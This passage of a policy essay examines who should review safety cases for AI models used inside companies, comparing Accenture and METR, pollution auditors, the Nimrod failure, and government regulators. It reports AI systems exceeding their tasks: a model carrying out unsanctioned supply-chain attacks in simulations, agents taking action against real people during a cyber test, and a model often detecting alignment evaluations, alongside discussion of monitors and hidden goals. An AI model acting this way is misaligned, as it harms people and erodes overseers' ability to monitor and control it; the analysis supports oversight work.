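Accenture therefore earns money by persuading other businesses to use the models it will evaluate. If its evaluators found that M could not be trusted with a company's code, they would be criticising a model closely related to the product their colleagues were selling. Accenture would fail Anthropic's conditions for a formal reviewer of Risk Reports if "financial interest" is read broadly, but might pass if the term covers only ownership.

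| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it to work inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Donors, with free model use from AI companies | Anthropic funds the evaluation work directly |
| Other business with Anthropic | None sold for profit | Sells services built on Claude |
| Main personal conflicts | Friendships, shared offices, moves between employers | Colleagues whose work depends on the partnership |
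| What it could lose after a harsh verdict | Access and free credits | Evaluation fees and a major commercial partnership |
| Record of public criticism of Anthropic's safety arguments | Several detailed reviews | The work is too new to have one |

Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it does not depend entirely on AI companies. Its reputation would also suffer badly if a model it had approved caused a disaster. But accounting firms had reputations to protect too, and some still approved bad accounts for valuable clients.

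Anthropic does not claim to have solved the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report findings.

Until there are, Accenture's work may be more useful for finding faults than for approving safety cases. If its red team shows how to get past M's monitor, Anthropic can reproduce the attack, so the commercial relationship matters little. But if Accenture reports finding nothing, readers have to wonder how hard it tried. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the sales teams, and not tying the evaluators' pay to the wider partnership, would help.

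### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Normally, each factory chose its auditor, agreed the fee and could hire somebody else the following year.

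The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made several changes together:

1. Factories no longer chose their auditors. The experiment assigned auditors to them at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was enough to cover proper measurements.
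3. Independent engineers went back to some factories and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' results.

Under the old rules, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of readings for particulates (tiny pieces of soot and dust in the air) were over the limit, but in the repeat measurements 59% were.

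A clean audit barely raised the chance that a factory was within the limit, from 41% to at most 44%. Out of 100 readings, 41 were within the limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if they passed all 41 of those, they also passed 52 of the 59 readings over the limit, or 88%. The ratio in the formula was therefore at most 1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14, close to the lenient reviewer's 1.06.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions among the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than replacing dishonest auditors.

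This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers assigned the rules at random and checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements. But it does not show how much each change contributed. Paying Accenture from a central fund while letting Anthropic keep choosing it might achieve much less than all the changes did together.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nominally independent review did not prevent a much deadlier British failure. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. A safety case completed the year before the fire was supposed to find dangers like this.

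The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on the safety case for the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft. The ministry had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser. At a meeting in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished, although it had left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The ministry team did not discover this, and QinetiQ did not ask the questions that would have revealed it.

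Haddon-Cave was scathing about all three organisations. QinetiQ never made its role clear, and it sent someone to the crucial meeting without a proper briefing. It then supported BAE's work without having read the reports. A reviewer who does not read a safety case is as likely to approve an unsound case as a sound one, so the approval is no evidence that the case is sound. The approval can also do harm, because others become less careful when they believe an expert has checked.

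Having someone other than the company that wrote the safety case pay the reviewer helps only if the payer wants to know about problems. QinetiQ would have passed some of the tests that Accenture fails. It was a separate company from BAE, which wrote the safety case, and its fees came from the ministry. But the ministry team was responsible for finishing the case and did not want to discover that much of the work remained.

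The deeper problem was that nearly everyone already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm this. METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 is uncomfortably similar in that weeks of public use without a major incident helped to justify agreement. But METR told readers how much its conclusion relied on that record, whereas the people who worked on the Nimrod case mostly didn't examine their assumption.

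METR's reviews are also detailed enough to show that it has read the documents. But failures like QinetiQ's become more likely once reviews are routine. If staff start using a new model every few weeks and a reviewer has ten working days for each one, the reviewer will be tempted to assume that each safety case is as good as the last.

### Remedies for AI safety cases

Central payment is the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund, which could pay reviewers a fixed fee whatever they concluded. Cost is not a serious obstacle. Commenting on quarterly cases from four companies would take about five full-time staff. Paying them $500,000 each would cost less than $3 million a year before overheads, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture.

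The companies should not control the fund, because they all benefit from lenient reviews. The fund also would not guarantee access, because a company could still turn away a particular reviewer. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers. Such a contract might guarantee access for two years and let an outside arbitrator, but not the company, dismiss the reviewer for misconduct.

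Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI because there are only a few frontier companies and not many more capable reviewers, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough qualified auditors for them. Reviewers also need time to learn how a company works, and much of that knowledge would be wasted if a new reviewer were drawn for every model. A more practical version would start with a list of qualified organisations, remove those with serious conflicts and draw one of the rest for a fixed term. Even if only three organisations remained, the company could not choose the friendliest one, and reviewers could not improve their chances of future work by being lenient.

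The clearest difference between pollution audits and safety case reviews is that engineers could return to a chimney with another instrument and learn whether the auditor had told the truth. No instrument measures whether a safety case is sound. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

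Some parts of a review can still be repeated. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests or re-interview a few employees. To check reviewers' judgement as well as their facts, the fund could occasionally give them an old safety case with a serious flaw added. If they approved four out of 20 such cases, that would suggest a P(approve | unsound) of about 20%, at least for flaws of that kind.

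The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took 78 working days, so 20 full-length trials would take 1,560, or nearly seven years of one person's time. Trials using shorter extracts would be more practical. They would show whether a reviewer notices a missing route to harm or a misleading test, but not whether the reviewer would resist pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake.

Hidden rejections have a simpler remedy, which medical researchers already use for clinical trials. The fund could announce each review before it began, naming the reviewer and the decision the review was meant to inform. If no result appeared, everyone would know that one was missing, even if confidentiality prevented the reviewer from explaining why.

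The Nimrod failure suggests some easier habits. Reviewers could agree on their role in writing before they start, and later list the documents they read, the tests they repeated and the questions the company did not answer. M's safety case could begin with its unresolved hazards, so that reviewers would know before any meeting if, say, 40% of all the hazards were still open. One named person could take responsibility for the conclusion.

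These habits would have helped with the Nimrod because competent engineers could have found the danger by inspecting the aircraft and reading its records. AI reviewers may do everything properly and still miss a model's hidden goals. They may also all make the same mistake, because many share the same training, friends and assumptions about how AI goes wrong. Random assignment and pooled payment cannot correct a mistake that every candidate would make. A panel could reduce this risk by including a safety engineer or security specialist from outside the AI field, provided the other members must answer that person's objections in writing.

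## Review by government bodies

Staff and directors work within the company whose model they are judging, and outside evaluators take part only if the company invites them. A government could compel a company to hand over evidence, or forbid it to use a model until an official had accepted the safety case. But as of December 2026, no authority in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union has to approve a model before its developer starts using it. Governments test some models and collect some reports, and Congress is debating bills that would go much further.

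### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it has no power to stop them from using a model. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes that work as "not intended to make policy recommendations".

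AISI also researches how to write safety cases. In 2024, it began to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, working with two frontier AI companies and with groups such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. A sketch works through one part of an argument in detail so that other people can look for flaws. For example, if a red team fails to break a safeguard, AISI wants a further argument that the team was skilled and had good reason to try hard. M's safety case relies on a red team's report, so its reviewers should ask for this argument too. AISI's research helps companies write better cases, but AISI does not have to accept or reject them.

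AISI's tests can produce findings that a company would rather keep private. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model simulated cybersecurity tests with its cyber safeguards switched off. It then published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026), which reports that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI relies on OpenAI's goodwill for early access, so its willingness to publish this is encouraging.

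AISI's December 2026 findings on monitoring illustrate what a public body can establish. A model is monitorable to the extent that someone watching its actions or its written reasoning can catch it misbehaving. AISI tracked the properties that make this possible in the frontier models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

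A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better as a result. Still, a company that sees only its own models would struggle to show that monitoring is getting harder across the industry. M's reviewers could use that finding to insist on new evidence for each version of M, instead of accepting a catch rate that staff measured on an older one. But they would have to check whether M's own monitor works with the tools and permissions M has inside the company. AISI's results also come from tests before public release, when staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

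UK AISI has had a serious accident of its own. In August, it reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume. The pause was the responsible choice, but if companies had needed AISI's results before using a new model, they would have had to wait weeks or go ahead without them.

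### The American centre and its government

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre in its current form, and Congress has not yet written it into law. A later secretary could therefore close it or change its purpose. Like AISI, it can test a model but cannot itself forbid a company to use one.

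Other parts of the US government have been more forceful. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. That month, the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, as described in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

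By mid-October, the administration had still not published its review framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. A company may therefore need government approval to release a model, and the public may not know what standard the model had to meet.

Export controls might also affect internal use. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, sent in August, five senators asked the administration whether it would use export controls to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so such an order could prevent some of their own staff from using a model. But it would restrict access by nationality, which has nothing to do with whether the safety case is sound.

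### Laws that reach internal use

Three sets of rules address internal use directly: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, all three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. None requires a company to wait for an official to approve its report.

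| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives what | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives similar summaries | The EU's AI Office receives the company's safety framework and reports on its models |
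| Must an official judge the argument? | No | No | No, but the AI Office can ask questions and test models |
| Can use go ahead meanwhile? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company itself finds the risk acceptable |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers normally send their summaries every three months, but can propose another reasonable schedule. If staff started using M the day after the company sent a summary, the state might hear nothing about M for three months. The office that receives the summaries coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the law does not require it to employ anyone who could find a flaw in M's safety case.

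The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.001% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sale, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably give companies more reason to be honest than the fine would.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but the reports go to a department with long experience of supervising financial companies. That experience may make it easier for the department to build a team that asks hard questions. But AI developers will not need the department's approval before their staff use a model.

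The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge that judgement later.

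It is less clear whether the European rules cover models used only inside a company. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market. A model that staff in California use for research and never sell might not be covered, even if it is more dangerous than any model the company sells. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

### The White House Accord

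The US government has so far preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation, and the vice president praised this approach at the September 29 launch of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

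In early December, the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- **December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
- **January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

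The order is a little awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. The standards are also internal, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets them without assessing whether they are strict enough. Auditors don't have to finish by a set date, so a company could hire one on December 31, give its staff M on January 2 and receive the first findings in the summer without missing a deadline.

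The accord could still be useful because outside review of internal safety arguments has mostly happened at Anthropic, and the accord commits five other companies to hiring an outside auditor. But if one of them ignored its auditor, the government would have to rely on bad publicity or on powers it holds for other reasons, such as export controls.

A coalition of advocacy groups asked for more than this in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups called for the government to set binding safety standards and for mandatory, independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

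### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would turn some of these ideas into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who would do the reviewing and how much they would affect unreleased models.

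| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would review | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government could block | It could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | The Commerce Secretary could block release, and could order an emergency halt |
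| Effect on internal use | The July version required large developers to report catastrophic risks from it | The licence concerns release | Evaluators would test models before internal use |

The FRONTIER Act would leave review to government-licensed private organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends this choice by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet, so simply paying CAISI to run them makes little sense. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that these organisations would compete on their record and could lose their licence for biased or shoddy work.

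That competition might also encourage lenient reviews. Policy Gradients expects developers to avoid verifiers who are slow or expensive, but a verifier who finds a serious problem will often seem slow to the company that has to fix it. If companies can choose their verifier, they can favour a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat could. The threat of losing a licence helps only if officials can recognise a lenient review, which requires some of the expertise that the bill is meant to get from the private sector.

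The July version of the FRONTIER Act contained little text establishing the government office that would license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the post responsible for this licensing appears in a single line among the bill's definitions. The same official would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, set minimum requirements for assessments and decide when a verifier should lose its licence. The penalties were larger than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

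The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. This is a stronger power than a right to receive reports, but it applies only at release, which is late for a model like M. If the company never intends to sell M, it never has to apply for approval.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving government a role in decisions about internal use. Its evaluators would test M before staff used it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, describes the bill's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

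The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. That is thirteen times as long as the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its public announcement. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill circulated by Anthropic would let the government block the release *or use* of a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

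The word "use" is important because it could allow the government to stop a model that never leaves the company, but the word "imminent" may limit that power considerably. If reviewers thought a model might be quietly corrupting the training of its successors, they would struggle to show that the harm was imminent, because it could be a year or more away. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, but this condition addresses only one of the ways a client can influence an auditor.

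### How Britain licenses nuclear sites

Britain's nuclear industry shows how inside reviewers and a government can examine the same safety case. Nobody can operate a nuclear power station there without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The operator writes the safety case and remains responsible for safety. An important case then passes through several layers of review:

1. **Independent assessors inside the operator.** These employees did not write the case, and they report outside the chain of command of the people who did.
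2. **A nuclear safety committee.** The operator must set one up, with some members from outside the company, and ask its advice on the most important safety matters. If the operator intends to reject the advice, it must tell the regulator and explain why.
3. **The regulator.** For certain steps, such as restarting a reactor after a long maintenance shutdown, the operator needs formal consent. The regulator can also order a shutdown.

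The committee can only advise, but its advice is hard to ignore because rejecting it alerts someone with the power to intervene. Anthropic's procedure has no equivalent, since executives can leave internal criticism unanswered without any government body learning of the disagreement.

Most changes at a nuclear site never reach the regulator. The operator sorts them by how much harm could follow if they were planned or carried out badly. Under a similar scheme for M, engineers might fix a bug under ordinary rules, but they might need an internal assessor's agreement to give M a new tool and the regulator's consent to let M change the training of later models. Nuclear operators could be tempted to put a risky change in too low a category, so the regulator inspects how they sort changes. AI companies make the corresponding judgement largely by themselves, as Anthropic does when it decides whether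 a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

Extra layers help only if the people in them think for themselves. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw in M's safety case. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3³ = 0.027,

or about 3%. If the second and third reviewers simply trust the first, it is still 30%. The organisations behind the Nimrod safety case made roughly this mistake.

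AI would also be harder to assess than nuclear reactors. The regulator spent about five years, from 2007 to 2012, assessing the reactor design now being built at Hinkley Point C. Reactor designs change slowly and engineers understand the physics well, whereas M might be obsolete within months and nobody can yet reliably measure whether it has hidden goals. A nuclear regulator can refuse consent until the operator supplies a missing calculation, but an AI regulator might have to refuse until someone made a scientific discovery. In practice, it would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which is partly a political decision.

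### Supervisors who work inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks year-round. The examiners read internal records, question staff and follow problems over time, much as METR's team can at Anthropic.

| | Bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
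| Why they are there | The law requires supervision | Anthropic invited them |
| What they can see | Records the bank must hand over | Material Anthropic has agreed to share |
| What can follow from a bad finding | Orders to stop a practice, fines, removal of executives | A critical report |
| What they can publish | Very little about an individual bank | Their conclusions, subject to redactions |

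METR has an advantage in the last row. Bank supervision is mostly secret, and a bank normally may not reveal its own supervisory rating, so customers have to trust that officials will act on what they learn.

Officials do not always act quickly on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The supervisors had access, expertise and legal power, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. An embedded government evaluator who objected to M's safety case could likewise spend months requesting changes without requiring them, while staff went on using M.

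There is also good evidence that some supervisors are more lenient than others. In the United States, state and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. When the economist Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues compared the two in 2014, they found that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often. State officials may have been more worried about hurting local banks and the local economy. This is a reason not to leave the review of AI safety cases to whichever government has most to gain from a company's success, although a national government may have that problem too.

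### What a government can add

The main advantage of government review is that it can compel companies to cooperate. METR depends on companies being willing to invite it back, but a regulator with legal powers could demand M's training records and question staff under penalty of law. It could also see every company's evidence and notice if one of them used a much weaker monitor than the rest.

Compulsory review would also change companies' incentives. Executives who delay M on their own must worry that a competitor will go ahead with a similar model. If every company has to pass the same review, being cautious puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. Voluntary review cannot ensure that every company is reviewed, however good the reviewers are. A national regulator can ensure it only within its own country, so companies would still worry about foreign rivals.

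Some risks also require security clearance to assess. Anthropic's staff could not judge on their own whether Claude might reveal nuclear weapons secrets, because the relevant facts are classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude for this. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to steal a company's models. If M's safety case wrongly assumed that nobody would steal M, an official with that knowledge might be the only reviewer able to identify the error.

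Another advantage is public accountability, since voters can remove a government and courts can overturn an unlawful decision. That accountability is much weaker if the government keeps its reasoning secret. The companies' summaries under SB 53 are confidential, and the federal framework was still unpublished in October. AISI's public account of GPT-6 Astra gave people more to judge than either, although AISI has no power over OpenAI.

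### Staff, pay and speed

Government bodies face the same shortage of experts as everyone else, and usually pay less. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, less than half of METR's top offer. They can still recruit some experts, because some people want to do this work in public service. UK AISI, for example, has attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

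Congress lets the main federal bank regulators set salaries outside the ordinary pay scale, and one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises. Britain's nuclear regulator also charges the companies it inspects. An AI regulator could use the same remedies. Companies would then pay for their own review, but they could not switch to a more lenient regulator.

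The slowness of government review may be harder to fix. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview in 24 hours before letting staff use it, and few government bodies could review an unfamiliar model that quickly. Evaluators already working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have a better chance because they could follow the model during training and read the safety case while staff wrote it.

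The law would also have to settle whether a company could start using M if the regulator had not reached a decision by a deadline. If it could, an understaffed regulator would approve models by default without examining them, whereas requiring a decision first would mean that the same shortage of staff delayed every company. Waiting is safer for a use that could do irreversible harm, such as letting M alter the training of its successors. Approval by default after a deadline seems more reasonable for routine coding under close monitoring.

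### Political pressure and capture

Governments want the economic and military benefits of AI, and they may fear that a rival country will get them first. Officials could therefore pass a weak safety case because the model was useful to them. They could also reject a sound one to punish a company that had annoyed the president.

In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Opposition politicians have a motive to say this, but the June request about export controls raised similar questions and had Republican support. CAISI is especially exposed to political pressure while it exists at the discretion of a cabinet secretary. A law that gave its head a fixed term and required written reasons for each decision would offer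 some protection.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, can happen without bribery. AI companies know the most about the technology, employ many former colleagues of the regulator's staff, and may later hire the current staff too. Christiano worked at CAISI before joining OpenAI's safety committee, and AISI recruits from the companies it tests. These moves also spread scarce knowledge, and Christiano's public statement on joining OpenAI's board was unflattering to the company. Still, an official who hopes for a job at Anthropic has much the same conflict of interest as a private evaluator who is already in talks about one.

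Senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before they can work for a bank they have recently supervised. An AI regulator could adopt this rule with little downside. It could also move its evaluators between companies every few years, though it would lose some of what they had learned about how each company works.

Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. Anthropic's draft bill would partly determine when officials could stop Anthropic's own models. The company has argued openly for the underlying proposals since June, and its engineers understand some of the dangers better than legislators do. Congress therefore has good reason to listen to Anthropic, but less reason to accept its view of how imminent a danger must be before the government can act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would provide one safeguard after it passed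 by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry.
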